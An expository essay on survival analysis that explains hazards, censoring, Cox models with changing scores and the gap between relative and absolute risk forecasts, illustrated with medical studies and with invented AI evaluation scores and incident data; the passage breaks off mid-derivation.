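# Relative and absolute near-term risk forecasts from evaluation scores that change over time

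## What a hazard is and how a changing score enters it

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event, such as a death or a machine failure, to happen. Its central quantity is the hazard, the rate at which the event occurs at a given moment among units that have not yet had it. A hazard model relates this rate to measurements such as a patient's blood pressure or an AI system's score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Many of these measurements change over time. A model that includes them may show which of two systems is at greater risk today without giving the probability that either will have the event in the next six months.

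### Hazard, survival and the window

*Regression Models and Life-Tables* (Cox, 1972), which introduced the field's best-known model, defines the hazard as a limit. The probability that the event falls in a short interval after time t, given that it has not happened before t, is divided by the length of the interval. As the interval shrinks, this ratio approaches the hazard h(t). A hazard is therefore a rate and has a unit of time, so 0.01 a month is the same hazard as 0.12 a year. It can exceed one. For example, a machine with a constant hazard of 2 a year breaks down after six months on average.

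The cumulative hazard H is the hazard added up over a period, which is the area under its curve. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, suggest reading it as the number of events one would expect per unit if the event could repeat. Most events of interest cannot repeat, and a unit that has had the event is no longer at risk, so the probability of the event is smaller than H. The survival probability, which is the chance of getting through the period without the event, is exp(−H), and the probability of the event is 1 − exp(−H).

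Suppose a unit's hazard stays at 1 percent a month. Over twelve months, H adds up to 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The survival probability is exp(−0.12), about 0.89, so the probability of the event is about 11 percent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses this conversion for an irreversible loss of human control over AI. H and the probability are nearly equal when H is this small, but the gap widens quickly as H grows. In the baseline case of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI development and its risks, a cumulative hazard of about 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

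The window is the future period that a risk forecast covers, starting at the prediction time. A probability means little without a stated window, because the same hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 6 percent over six months and about 45 percent over five years.

When time is counted in steps, such as the turns of a conversation, the hazard at a step is the probability that the event happens at that step, given that it has not happened earlier. Survival is the product of one minus the hazard at each step so far.

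### Censoring

Observation often stops before the event has happened. Statisticians call this censoring, and Clark and colleagues list three ways it arises: the study closes, the patient drops out of contact, or a different event makes further follow-up impossible. A censored unit still provides information, because we know the event had not happened when observation ended.

Discarding censored patients can greatly inflate a hazard estimate, as one of Cox's examples shows. It includes 21 leukaemia patients who were in remission on a drug. Nine relapsed, and observation of the other twelve ended while they were still well. The 21 patients spent a total of 359 weeks at risk, so if the hazard is constant, the estimate is 9/359, or about 2.5 percent a week. An analyst who dropped the twelve censored patients would count nine relapses in 109 weeks and estimate 8.3 percent a week, more than three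 times the estimate from all 21 patients.

The calculation with all 21 patients assumes that censoring is uninformative, which means that units leaving observation are as likely to have the event later as similar units that stay. Clark and colleagues give the standard example of a violation, in which patients quit a trial because their condition is getting worse. A developer that withdraws an AI model after alarming test results would create the same problem. If the withdrawn models were the closest to a serious incident, the hazard estimated from the remaining models would be too low. Cox adds that the assumption can be tested only with suitable supplementary information.

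### The model with a changing score

Cox's model, the proportional-hazards model, takes this form for a single score:

h(t) = h0(t) × exp(b × Z(t))

Here h(t) is the unit's hazard at time t and Z(t) is its score at that time. The baseline hazard h0(t) is the hazard of a unit whose score is zero. It may rise or fall with time, but all units share it. The coefficient b measures how strongly the hazard depends on the score. Analysts estimate it by comparing the score of each unit that has the event with the scores of the units still at risk at that time. Because the score is in the exponent, each extra point multiplies the hazard by the same factor, exp(b). With b = 0.5, one point multiplies the hazard by 1.65 and two points multiply it by 2.72. If a higher score means greater safety, b is negative.

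The hazard ratio is one unit's hazard divided by another's at the same moment. In the leukaemia data, Cox compared the patients on the drug, with a score of 0, to 21 patients in a control group, with a score of 1. The estimate of b was 1.65, so the control group relapsed at 5.2 times the rate of the treated group. The estimate was very uncertain because there were so few patients, and the 95 percent limits on b correspond to hazard ratios of about 2.2 and 13.5.

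Those scores never changed, and neither did the hazard ratio between the two groups, which is why the model is called "proportional". Cox notes in passing that the scores may be functions of time. When they are, the hazard ratio between two units is exp(b × (difference in their current scores)), and it changes whenever that difference changes. The model still assumes that a one-point difference multiplies the hazard by the same factor early and late, which does not always hold in real data.

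In practice, analysts split each unit's history into intervals in which the predictors stay constant. *Time-varying predictors*, a textbook chapter on Cox regression, does this for 362 people who had used opioid painkillers without a prescription. Their histories fill 1,853 rows, each with a start time, a stop time and the predictor values between them. The event was first heroin use, reported by 27 people. People who had become dependent on opioids had 2.88 times the hazard of those who had not, with a 95 percent interval from 1.32 to 6.30.

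The chapter interprets this ratio both as a comparison between people and as the change in one person's hazard when they become dependent. The second interpretation requires much more from the data. Fisher and Lin (1999), in *Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Proportional-Hazards Regression Model*, describe a useless treatment that patients receive only after a complication that doubles the hazard of death. In a regression containing only the treatment, the treatment would appear to double the hazard. Similarly, an AI developer might retrain a model to lower its score on a dangerous-capability test without making an incident any less likely, even if models with low scores do have fewer incidents.

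The analyst also has to choose which value counts as the score at time t. Fisher and Lin describe a study of heart patients in which researchers recorded smoking status every six months. When the researchers used the latest status, smoking appeared to help patients survive, though the effect was not statistically significant. This was because most of those who died had been smokers, but many had stopped by their last check before death, in several cases apparently because they were already in hospital with heart trouble. When the researchers used an earlier reading instead, smoking significantly raised the risk. For an AI system, the score could be, for example, the latest evaluation, the one before it, an average over several months, or the highest so far, and these choices can rank the same systems differently.

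### Relative and absolute forecasts

A relative forecast ranks units by risk or gives the ratio between their risks. An absolute forecast gives the probability that a particular unit has the event within a stated window. Even when the hazard ratio is known exactly, the relative forecast can be right and the absolute forecast wrong.

*How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer trial in which a treatment halves the hazard in two groups of patients. Without treatment, the hazard is 0.025 a year for patients with no other illness and 0.075 a year for patients with one. After five years, the treatment has raised survival by 5.8 percentage points in the first group and 14.9 points in the second. The hazard ratio is 0.5 in both groups, so the difference in benefit comes entirely from their different untreated hazards.

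A hazard ratio also differs from a ratio of probabilities. In another of their examples, the treatment again halves the hazard, from 0.05 to 0.025 a year, but the five-year probability of the event falls to 53 percent of its untreated value, not 50 percent. This gap is small and shrinks as events become rarer, but it matters when events are common or the time window is long.

### What counts as a unit in AI work

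In medicine the unit is nearly always a patient. Work on AI uses several units, and a hazard for one does not transfer directly to another. The table gives typical choices; the rows for deployed models and developers are illustrations.

| Unit | Clock | Event | Changing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Turns | First wrong answer after a correct one | How far the user's prompts have shifted |
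| One agent run | Steps, or the time a human would need | The agent fails or stops early | Errors made so far in the run |
| One deployed model | Months in use | First serious incident | Latest capability or safety evaluation |
| One developer | Months | First incident it must report | Capability of its strongest model |
| The whole frontier | Months | Loss of human control | Highest capability reached anywhere |

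The most data comes from conversations. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) followed nine language models through 36,951 turns in which a simulated user pressed them to abandon a correct answer. The event was the first inconsistent answer, and a conversation that stayed correct for eight turns counted as censored. The changing scores measured how far the user's prompts had moved in meaning. An abrupt shift from one prompt to the next sharply raised the hazard. A large total shift over the conversation was associated with a lower hazard, perhaps because the models in conversations still running by then were less prone to inconsistency. Key measures of drift also failed the test of proportionality, so a single fixed b described their effects poorly.

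The event needs a more careful definition for agent runs. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), the event is an agent's first "claim", which ends its episode, and agents that never make one are censored at step 20. The paper's model has a separate baseline term for each step, which is the discrete-time counterpart of h0(t).

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used a different measure of time for agent runs, the time a human would need for the task. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard per human-minute and therefore a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a half-life of 59 minutes, which implies a hazard of about 1.2 percent a minute. Under the same assumption, it would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes. METR, the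 research organisation that collected the data, had measured the task length for 80 percent success at 15 minutes.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, stopped assuming a constant hazard after Gus Hamilton's new analysis of METR's data found a falling hazard for every model. But the data contain many tasks of different lengths, and the average hazard can fall across tasks without falling within any of them. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 1 percent a minute and the other half 5 percent. The average hazard starts at 3 percent. After an hour it is down to 1.3 percent because most of the attempts still going are on the easier tasks, although the hazard within each task has not changed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success curves of the kind METR fits are always compatible with constant hazards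 that differ between tasks, provided the curves decline gently enough. Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models and found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. The start of a long task is therefore not equivalent to a short task, and a hazard inferred from tasks of different lengths may not describe any single run.

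Converting a hazard per conversation into a hazard per month requires knowing how many conversations take place each month. If each conversation with a deployed model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a serious incident, and the model has 10,000 separate conversations a month, its hazard is about 0.01 a month. With a hundred times the traffic and the same evaluation score, the hazard is about 1 a month.

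The frontier as a whole is a single unit with no others to compare it to, and it has not had the event, so there is no data from which to estimate b or the baseline hazard. *Agreements Have a Clock* lets the frontier's hazard depend on the level of capability, the pace at which capability advances and the stock of safety knowledge, but the 75 percent in its baseline case comes from the model's calibration, not from the frequency of past catastrophes.

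### Two systems

An invented example illustrates the difference between relative and absolute forecasts. The units are deployed models, and the event is a model's first serious incident. An evaluator scores each model every month on a test of dangerous capabilities, where a higher score means more danger. The baseline hazard is constant at 0.002 a month, so a model whose score stayed at zero would have about a 2.4 percent chance of an incident in a year. The coefficient b is 0.5 per point.

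System A scores 4 and stays there. System B scores 3 today and gains 0.4 points a month. Their hazards today are:

- System A: 0.002 × exp(0.5 × 4) = 0.002 × 7.39, or about 0.0148 a month.
- System B: 0.002 × exp(0.5 × 3) = 0.002 × 4.48, or about 0.0090 a month.

System A's risk today is exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times System B's. This ratio doesn't depend on the baseline or on B's monthly gain of 0.4 points, but both affect the risk over the next six months.

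## How a hazard model ranks systems without knowing their level of risk

The ratio of 1.65 between Systems A and B depends only on their current scores and on b. Cox's method estimates b from past incidents without estimating the baseline hazard. An analyst can therefore use a fitted model to rank systems by risk without knowing whether all of them are safe or all of them are dangerous.

### From incidents to an estimate of b

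The table below shows made-up data for three deployed models, P, Q and R, over six months. Each row covers a period in which one model's score stayed the same.

| Model | From month | To month | Score | Incident at end of row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| R | 0 | 3 | 1 | No |
| R | 3 | 6 | 2 | No |

The analyst takes the incidents one at a time. At month 2, when Q has its incident, all three models are still at risk, and together they form what statisticians call the risk set. Given that one of them has an incident at that moment, the probability that it is Q is Q's hazard divided by the sum of the three hazards:

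h0 × exp(3b) / [h0 × exp(4b) + h0 × exp(3b) + h0 × exp(b)]

The baseline hazard h0 multiplies every term, so it cancels:

exp(3b) / [exp(4b) + exp(3b) + exp(b)]

Gill (1984), in *Understanding Cox's Regression Model*, explains that the same cancellation happens at every event. The baseline can have any shape. If b is 0.5, the probability that the event happens to Q is 4.48 / (7.39 + 4.48 + 1.65), or 33.1 percent, compared with 54.7 percent for P and 12.2 percent for R. Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson (2026), in *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model*, compare each event to a lottery in which every unit holds a number of tickets, here 7.39 for P, 4.48 for Q and 1.65 for R. The tickets determine each unit's chance of winning a draw, but the number of draws in a year depends on the baseline.

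The analyst doesn't know b, and estimates it by finding the value that makes the observed outcomes most probable. From the month-2 incident alone, the best value is 0.23, which gives Q a 34.6 percent chance of being the system that has the incident. By month 5, Q has left the risk set and R's score has risen to 2, so the probability that P has the next incident is exp(4b) / [exp(4b) + exp(2b)]. The partial likelihood is the product of the month-2 and month-5 probabilities. It is 0.167 at b = 0, 0.242 at b = 0.5 and 0.229 at b = 1. It peaks at 0.246 when b is about 0.65, so that is the estimate.

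Multiplying the baseline by ten does not change this estimate. With a baseline of 0.002 a month and b = 0.5, the three hazards at month 2 are 0.0148, 0.0090 and 0.0033, and Q's share of the total is 33.1 percent. With a baseline of 0.02, all three hazards are ten times larger and Q's share is still 33.1 percent. Q's share is also unchanged at every other value of b, so the peak does not move. A fleet with the higher baseline would have more incidents, which would make the estimate of b more precise but would not push it up or down.

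For the same reason, months without incidents contribute nothing to the estimate of b. Cox points out that the baseline might have been zero in those months. They are still needed to estimate the baseline, and therefore the level of risk. When scores never change, the partial likelihood depends only on the order in which units have their events, so the same sequence of incidents gives the same b whether it spans one year or ten.

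A rise in score shared by every system also cancels out. If P, Q and R had all scored two points higher, b = 0.5 would make every hazard 2.72 times as large but leave every ratio in the calculation unchanged. Therneau and colleagues show this for patients' ages, which all increase at the same speed, and add that it holds only when the score enters the exponent as a simple multiple. This matters for AI because the capabilities of competing systems tend to rise together. The estimate of b comes from differences between systems at the same moment, so using it to predict what happens when every system gains two points is an extrapolation that cannot be tested with the partial likelihood.

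The precision of b depends mainly on the number of incidents. Each incident adds information equal to the variance of the scores in the risk set, with each model weighted by its estimated relative hazard, so an incident among models with identical scores adds none. With the two incidents in the example, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95 percent interval for b from about −1.0 to 2.3, which is too wide to show whether a higher score goes with more risk or less. The formula itself is doubtful with so few events.

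When systems are ranked by today's hazard using a single score, only the sign of the coefficient b affects the order. If b is positive, systems with higher scores rank as more hazardous. The size of b affects the ratios between their hazards. When the model uses several scores, such as one for dangerous capabilities and one for safeguards, the sizes of the coefficients can also affect the ranking of a system that does badly on one score and well on the other. Whether the ranking matches later incidents has to be checked separately, using measures of discrimination.

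### What the records must contain

The table above has the layout that standard survival software takes as input, with one row per unit per interval and the score known at the start of that interval. Several rows for one unit do not count as several units, because the calculation uses only one row per unit at each event. It never uses Q's first-month score of 2, because no incident happened that month. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* uses a similar layout, with one row per agent per step, but fits a logistic regression, which estimates the baseline term for each step instead of cancelling it.

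Fitting the model doesn't require forecasting anyone's score. The month-2 calculation uses the scores just before month 2, not R's later rise to 2, because using a later score would be an error. Therneau and colleagues give the example of a patient who had blood tests on days 0, 90 and 120 and died on day 185. The correct value for day 45 is the day-0 reading. Drawing a straight line between the first two readings would use the day-90 result before anyone had it, even though the line would look more realistic.

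Fisher and Lin accept some interpolation when readings are far apart, because the calculation needs a current score for every unit in the risk set. Carrying the last reading forward is safer, but if a developer evaluates its model once a quarter, the score may be nearly three months old when an incident occurs.

Grouping subjects by something that happens later can make a meaningless label appear to have a large effect. Therneau and colleagues took data on patients with advanced lung cancer, assumed monthly visits for up to a year, and at each visit labelled a random 5 percent of patients as responding to treatment. Patients who ever received the label appeared to do much better than those who never did, with a hazard ratio of 1.9 and a p-value below 0.001, because patients who died early had fewer visits at which to receive it. A comparison between AI models that eventually passed a safety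 audit and models that never did would have the same flaw if developers withdrew some models after early incidents. A score that starts at 0 for every model and changes to 1 on the day that model passes avoids this flaw.

### Today's order and the order over a window

A ranking of two systems by today's hazard may not hold over the next six months, because risk over a window depends on the cumulative hazard. When the path of a system's score Z(t) is known, *Time-dependent covariates* (Waagepetersen, 2024) gives the cumulative hazard as the integral of h0(t) × exp(b × Z(t)) over the window, where h0(t) is the baseline hazard and b is the score's coefficient. If the baseline is constant, it multiplies both systems' totals equally, so comparing them requires only the accumulated relative hazard, the integral of exp(b × Z(t)).

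System A stays at a score of 4, so its relative hazard is 7.39 throughout and accumulates to 7.39 × t after t months. System B starts at 3 and gains 0.4 points a month, which gives

4.48 × [exp(0.2t) − 1] / 0.2

Over three months the totals are 22.2 for A and 18.4 for B, so A is riskier. Over six months they are 44.3 and 52.0, and over a year they are 88.7 and 224.6, so B is riskier over both of these periods. B's score passes A's after 2.5 months, but its total doesn't pass A's until about 4.6 months because B starts out safer.

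The time of the flip hardly depends on b. It is 4.8 months if b is 0.25 and 4.4 months if b is 1. The time depends heavily on how fast B's score rises. If the score rose by 0.2 points a month, the flip would come after 9.3 months. A better forecast of B's score could therefore settle which system is riskier over six months, while a better estimate of b would help little.

This comparison depends on how the baseline changes over time, but not on its level. If the baseline halved every two months, for example because developers kept improving safeguards that the score does not measure, the early months would count for more. The six-month totals would be 18.7 for A and 17.9 for B, so A would still rank higher. An analyst can skip this calculation only when one system's score stays above the other's for the whole window, because today's order then holds for any baseline.

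### When the effect of the score changes

So far we have assumed that b stays constant over time. Therneau and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly, using data on 137 men with lung cancer, 128 of whom died during follow-up. Each man was given a Karnofsky score, a clinician's rating of how well a patient can carry out daily activities, once at the start. Early on, a patient with a score of 40 had about 5.7 times the hazard of a patient with a score of 75, but by 200 days the ratio was close to one.

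A model with a fixed b averages over this change and implies a ratio of about 3.3 at all times, which is too low in the first weeks and too high after six months. When Therneau and colleagues fitted separate coefficients for the first three months, the next three months and the time after that, only the first differed clearly from zero. They chose the cut points after seeing a plot of the effect, so they warn that a formal test of the difference would be biased.

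They suggest that in such an acute illness, a rating more than six months old may no longer be relevant, or that most of the patients with the lowest scores had already left. At the start, 28 percent of patients had a score of 40 or less, compared with 4 percent of those remaining at 200 days. Both explanations could apply to an AI model that its developer evaluates only at launch. Regular re-evaluation would replace stale scores, but the models remaining in use would still tend to be the more robust ones.

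As b shrinks toward zero, the hazards move closer together, but a ranking based on a single score reverses only if b changes sign. With two scores, the order can change before either effect changes sign, because one effect may fade while the other persists. A common check is to add a term to the model that multiplies the score by time or by the logarithm of time. If the term's coefficient differs clearly from zero, the effect of the score is changing over time.

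### When the score reacts to approaching trouble

The heart-patient study in which smoking at first looked harmless was the Coronary Artery Surgery Study. It randomly assigned patients with mild chest pain to early bypass surgery or drug treatment. *Effects of smoking on survival and morbidity* (Cavender, Rogers and colleagues, 1992) followed its 780 patients for an average of 11.2 years. In the paper's first analysis, the score was 1 if the patient was smoking at the latest six-monthly check and 0 otherwise.

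A man might smoke for years, have a heart attack, quit, report at his next check that he no longer smoked, and die before the one after that. The partial likelihood would then compare his score of 0 at death with the scores of survivors, many of whom still smoked. Enough deaths like this made current smoking look mildly protective.

The researchers reversed the result by lagging smoking status. They used status at entry for the first two six-month intervals, and after that they used the next-to-last check instead of the last. They also tried the percentage of follow-up during which the patient had smoked. This measure again showed significant harm, and it is the one they published. Cavender and colleagues report that, among patients who smoked at entry, those who continued had a relative risk of death of 1.73.

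They also report that 80 percent of the patients who quit were alive after ten years, compared with 69 percent of those who continued. That comparison is biased in the other direction, because a patient had to live long enough to quit.

Epidemiologists call this the "sick quitter" effect, and it is still a problem. In *Post-diagnostic smoking cessation and heart-disease mortality* (2026), quitting after a diagnosis of heart or lung disease was associated with higher heart-disease mortality, but the association reversed after the analysis adjusted for other differences between patients. *Tobacco smoking and all-cause mortality in a large Australian cohort study* limits the effect by excluding people who already had cancer or cardiovascular disease when they joined. Excluding them makes sense for measuring the harm from smoking, but it would make less sense for a forecast because it removes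 the people most likely to have the event.

A score that reacts to trouble can still be useful for ranking. A patient who quit smoking last week after a heart attack is in danger, and a model that could recognise this would rank patients better. In the heart study, however, people who had never smoked and people who had just quit in hospital both scored 0, so the score did not distinguish them.

The equivalent in AI would be a developer that retrains a model after a series of near misses. The model's safety score improves, but if the retraining did not fix the underlying fault, a serious incident may soon follow. In data with many such cases, good safety scores would be associated with high hazards. Using the score from the previous evaluation would help if developers react within one evaluation period, but it would also discard the newest information about every model that really had become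 safer. Fisher and Lin suggest adding the trigger, here the number of recent near misses, to the hazard model as a second variable. That works only if some developers retrain without near misses or have near misses without retraining, because a regression can't separate the effects of two variables that always move together.

### The same score with a different history

Two systems with the same score today may have had different scores in the past. *A review of the methods used to define glucocorticoid exposure* describes a study of infections among people taking steroids. Compared with not taking the drug, taking a daily dose equivalent to 5 mg of prednisolone raised the risk of serious infection by 11 percent after three months, 30 percent after six months, 55 percent after a year and 100 percent after three years. A model containing only the current dose would give the same hazard for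 all four durations.

The study used a weighted cumulative exposure model, which replaces the current value with a weighted sum of past values. As *survivalGPU* (Poirot-Bourdain, Van Straaten and colleagues, 2026) describes, the weight on each dose depends on how long ago the patient had it. The analyst estimates the curve of weights from the data, up to a cutoff beyond which doses no longer count. The weighted sum then enters the partial likelihood like any other changing score. Even a simple curve needs at least three coefficients, where the ordinary model has one, so a handful of incidents is too few to estimate it.

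How much of the past a hazard model should include varies from case to case. *Impact of time-varying cumulative bevacizumab exposures on survival*, a reanalysis of a colorectal cancer trial, found that only doses from the last two to three weeks had much effect on the current hazard of death. No comparable estimate exists for AI incidents, and the choice can change a ranking. Suppose b is still 0.5, the hazard depends on the average of the last three monthly scores, and B was already gaining 0.4 points a month. B's average today is then 2.6, and the hazard ratio between A and B is 2.0 instead of 1.65. The six-month totals become 44.3 for A and 42.6 for B, so A remains the riskier system over the whole window.

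A hazard model can also include the slope of the score alongside its current value, as *Delayed kernels for longitudinal survival analysis and dynamic prediction* describes. If the coefficient on the slope were above 1.25, B would already be the riskier system, despite its lower score.

Past scores help predict an AI model's current hazard even when they have no lasting effect on it. Knudsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *On the limitations for causal inference in Cox models with time-varying treatment*, trace this to frailty, meaning unmeasured differences in vulnerability. Suppose half of all AI models are fragile, with a baseline hazard of 0.01 a month, the other half have a baseline hazard of 0.001, and no evaluation can tell them apart. Two models have gone a year without an incident. The first scored 4 all year, while the second scored 0 until it rose to 4 today. With b = 0.5,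 59 percent of fragile models would have an incident during a year at a score of 4, so the first model is less likely to be fragile than the second. The probabilities are 31 and 47 percent, which give expected hazards of 0.028 and 0.039 a month at the same current score. Here the longer exposure goes with the lower hazard, the opposite of the steroid example.

Knudsen and colleagues conclude that the current value of a treatment can never realistically summarise its history if the treatment has any effect. In their worked example, treated patients die at a rate of 0.4 during the first unit of time after starting treatment and 0.2 after that. They set the hazard of untreated patients so that the treated group as a whole always dies at two-thirds of the untreated rate. A Cox model with current treatment as its only score reproduces this ratio exactly. Treatment from the start would raise survival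 at time 3 by 22 percentage points, but the model implies a rise of only 14, because the treated group always includes recent starters who are still dying at the higher rate.

They object to causal claims. For ranking, the model still gives the average hazard among all units with a given current score, which is useful as long as new units have histories like those in the data. A fast-rising system such as B may have a different history, because it could have only just reached a score of 4, while most of the systems used to estimate b had been at that level for months.

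## Why the probability of an event depends on the future score

System A has a hazard of 0.0148 a month today, and System B has a hazard of 0.0090. The probability of an incident within six months depends on the hazard throughout those months. A's score stays at 4, so its hazard stays the same. Its cumulative hazard over six months is 6 × 0.0148, or 0.089, and the probability is 1 − exp(−0.089), or 8.5 percent. B's score is rising by 0.4 points a month, so its probability depends on scores that nobody has measured yet.

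### From a score path to a probability

Take a score that evolves regardless of whether the event happens, and suppose an analyst knows its whole path for the next w months. The survival probability is then exp(−H), where, with today as time 0,

H = integral from 0 to w of h0(u) × exp(b × Z(u)) du

In practice the analyst doesn't know the path, and many are possible. Each has its own H and its own survival probability. Averaging the survival probabilities, with each path weighted by how likely it is given the scores so far, and subtracting the result from one gives the absolute forecast:

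P(event within w months) = 1 − E[exp(−H)]

Here E is the average over possible paths. Only b comes entirely from past data. The probability depends on the score Z(u) from now to the end of the window, and today's reading gives only its starting value. It also depends on the future baseline h0(u), whose level is a separate problem.

Zheng and Heagerty (2005), in *Partly Conditional Survival Models for Longitudinal Data*, state that calculating a patient's survival probability from a model with a changing score requires either the score's future values or an average over their distribution, given the patient's history. Without one of these, the model gives only the risk at a single moment. *Harnessing repeated measurements of predictor variables for clinical risk prediction*, a review of clinical methods, likewise describes these models as estimating instantaneous risk at any time for people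 who have survived until then.

A standard survival prediction function in the statistics language R requires the user to supply the path of any changing score, interval by interval. Its manual page, R Documentation's *survfit.coxph*, warns that it is easy to produce a senseless prediction this way. In *survfit function?*, a mailing list reply, Therneau gives the example of a model containing monthly unemployment. To get a prediction, the user must supply an unemployment rate for every future month. Therneau says this is easy to code, but choosing a relevant scenario is hard. The output is the probability of the event if that scenario comes true. It becomes a forecast only when the analyst weighs it against the other scenarios.

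The future values of a few scores are nearly certain. Therneau, Crowson and Atkinson (2026) give two examples in *Using Time Dependent Covariates and Time Dependent Coefficients in the Cox Model*: a patient's age, and the total dose of a drug for someone who reliably takes one 5 mg tablet a day. The number of months since an AI model's release is as predictable as age. The number of users admitted in a planned rollout, with a set number of new users each month, is more like the total dose, because the developer may abandon the plan just as a patient may stop taking the tablets.

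The formula also assumes that nothing else removes the unit during the window. Duffie, Saita and Wang (2007), in *Multi-period corporate default prediction with stochastic covariates*, found that this matters a great deal for companies. Of the 2,770 American industrial firms in their data from 1980 to 2004, 497 defaulted, while 872 left through a merger or acquisition and 877 for other reasons, mostly gaps in the data. A firm that has merged can no longer default, so they gave other exits their own hazard. The probability of default is then the chance that the firm is still present at each moment multiplied by its default hazard at that moment, summed over the window and averaged over the possible score paths.

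The same adjustment applies to AI models that developers replace. If B's hazard of being replaced for commercial reasons is 0.05 a month, the probability that it has an incident within six months while still in service falls from 9.9 to 8.3 percent. The rest of this section ignores such exits.

### Scores that end with the unit

The derivation began with a score that evolves regardless of the event, but many scores do not. In a 1980 textbook, the statisticians Kalbfleisch and Prentice called a score external if it evolves independently of the event and internal if the unit itself generates it. Fisher and Lin list age, time of day and, in a study of asthma attacks, air pollution as external. Blood pressure, immune cell counts and the Karnofsky rating are internal, since a patient has to be alive to have them.

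With an internal score, the usual formula for calculating survival from hazard no longer works. Suppose a doctor somehow had a patient's blood pressure readings for each of the next six months. Putting them into the formula might give a cumulative hazard of 0.1, and so about a 10 percent chance of death. But a reading in month six means that the patient is alive in month six, so the probability of death before then is zero. Smith, Christodouleas and Hwang (2019) write in *Understanding the predictive value of continuous markers for censored survival data* that the survival function for an internal score is often "trivially 1".

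Fisher and Lin conclude that a model with changing scores usually loses the ability to predict, for two reasons. Future values are usually unknown until someone observes them, and if the score is something like blood pressure, knowing its future values would reveal the outcome. A better forecast of the score solves only the first problem. Neither problem arises when the scores stay fixed from the start, so doctors can use models with fixed scores to show a patient survival curves with and without smoking.

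None of this affects the estimate of b. Waagepetersen notes that the distinction between internal and external scores matters only for prediction, not for fitting the model. Cortese and Andersen (2010) likewise write in *Competing risks and time-dependent covariates* that analysts can still estimate hazards when a score is internal, but that predicting survival from them is "no longer feasible".

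That is true of the hazards on their own, but Duffie and colleagues produced forecasts using two internal scores. These were the firm's stock return over the past year and its distance to default, which measures how far the firm's assets exceed its debts relative to how much those assets fluctuate. Their other two scores, a Treasury interest rate and the return on the S&P 500 share index, were external. They assumed that each firm's internal scores follow a path that affects the chance of default but would have continued unchanged if the firm had not failed. Under this assumption, they proved that the formula with E[exp(−H)] holds for any firm still in business on the day of the forecast. The average has to include all the paths that scores would take without any failures, not only the paths of firms that survive.

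Bluhmki, Putter and colleagues (2019) object to this kind of construction in *Bootstrapping complex time‐to‐event data without individual patient data*. They discuss simulations of cancer trials that draw a time of disease progression for every patient in advance. Some patients then die before their cancer progresses, and it is unclear what a progression date means for someone already dead. In one common version, a patient can have two dates of death. They prefer to simulate forward in time, drawing the next change in a patient's condition only while the patient is alive. Waagepetersen similarly suggests simulating an internal score and the event together until the event occurs.

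The dispute is mostly about interpretation, since Bluhmki and colleagues report that the two procedures give the same survival times on average in their example. The imaginary path is also less strange for an AI product than for a patient. "The score System B would have had in June if its developer had not withdrawn it in March" has a fairly clear meaning, and an evaluator with a copy of the model could measure that score.

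A more serious weakness is the assumption that events don't influence one another. Duffie and colleagues assume that one firm's default has no direct effect on another's default hazard, and they cite later tests showing that this part of the model fits the data poorly. AI developers are probably linked in a similar way. After a serious incident with one company's model, the others might tighten their safeguards, or attackers might learn a method that works on several models.

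### Which AI scores are internal

A product's own evaluation results are usually internal. If the developer withdraws the model after a serious incident, the results stop. If the model stays in service, the developer will probably retrain it or add safeguards, and later results will reflect the incident. Either way, B's scores for the next six months would contain information about whether B had an incident. The number of errors an agent has made so far in a run is also internal, because errors stop when the run ends.

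An archived copy of a model is a partial exception. Evaluators can keep testing its unchanged weights after an incident, so we cannot infer from the existence of a later score whether an incident occurred. But that score applies to the archived copy and may no longer apply to the version in use.

The frontier trend, the highest score any model has reached so far, is external for most single products. It would keep rising even if B's developer withdrew B tomorrow. Smith and colleagues call such a score "ancillary" because a process outside the unit drives it. They distinguish it from a "defined" score such as age, whose future is fixed in advance. An ancillary score removes the second of Fisher and Lin's problems but not the first, because someone still has to forecast the trend.

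Whether a score is internal or external also depends on the unit and the event. For the company with the strongest model, the frontier trend is largely its own evaluation record, and an incident at the company could slow the trend. If the unit is the whole frontier and the event is a loss of human control, the trend is internal. A reading from next year would imply that people were still running evaluations, which is evidence, though not proof, that they had not lost control. In a conversation, the content of the user's prompts is external if it is scripted in advance, but internal if the user reacts to the model's answers.

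Ranks need particular care. Smith and colleagues converted a blood marker into a rank among surviving patients to compare markers with different scales. This made the score internal, because a patient's rank could change whenever someone else died. An AI model's percentile among all models still in service is also internal. It can rise because a competitor was withdrawn after an incident, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

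More flexible statistical methods still require this distinction. *Nonparametric estimation of conditional survival function with time-varying covariates using DeepONet* (2026) replaces the exponential form of Cox's model with a neural network but still assumes that scores are external.

### Holding the score fixed

The simplest way to avoid forecasting a score is to assume that it won't change. Davies, Coolen and Galla (2021), in *Retarded kernels for longitudinal survival analysis and dynamic prediction*, report that survival predictions commonly use the first measurements as fixed values. This shortcut has two versions, with different errors. An analyst can fit a model to the first measurement alone, and the estimated baseline then absorbs the score growth that was typical of past units. Or the analyst can take b and the baseline from a model with changing scores and hold the score at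 today's value. This second version doesn't account for future growth, and its error is easy to calculate.

Suppose the baseline is constant and the score rises by g points a month. If h is today's hazard, the hazard u months from now is h × exp(b × g × u). Over a window of w months, the frozen score gives a cumulative hazard of h × w. Adding up the rising hazard gives

h × [exp(bgw) − 1] / (bg)

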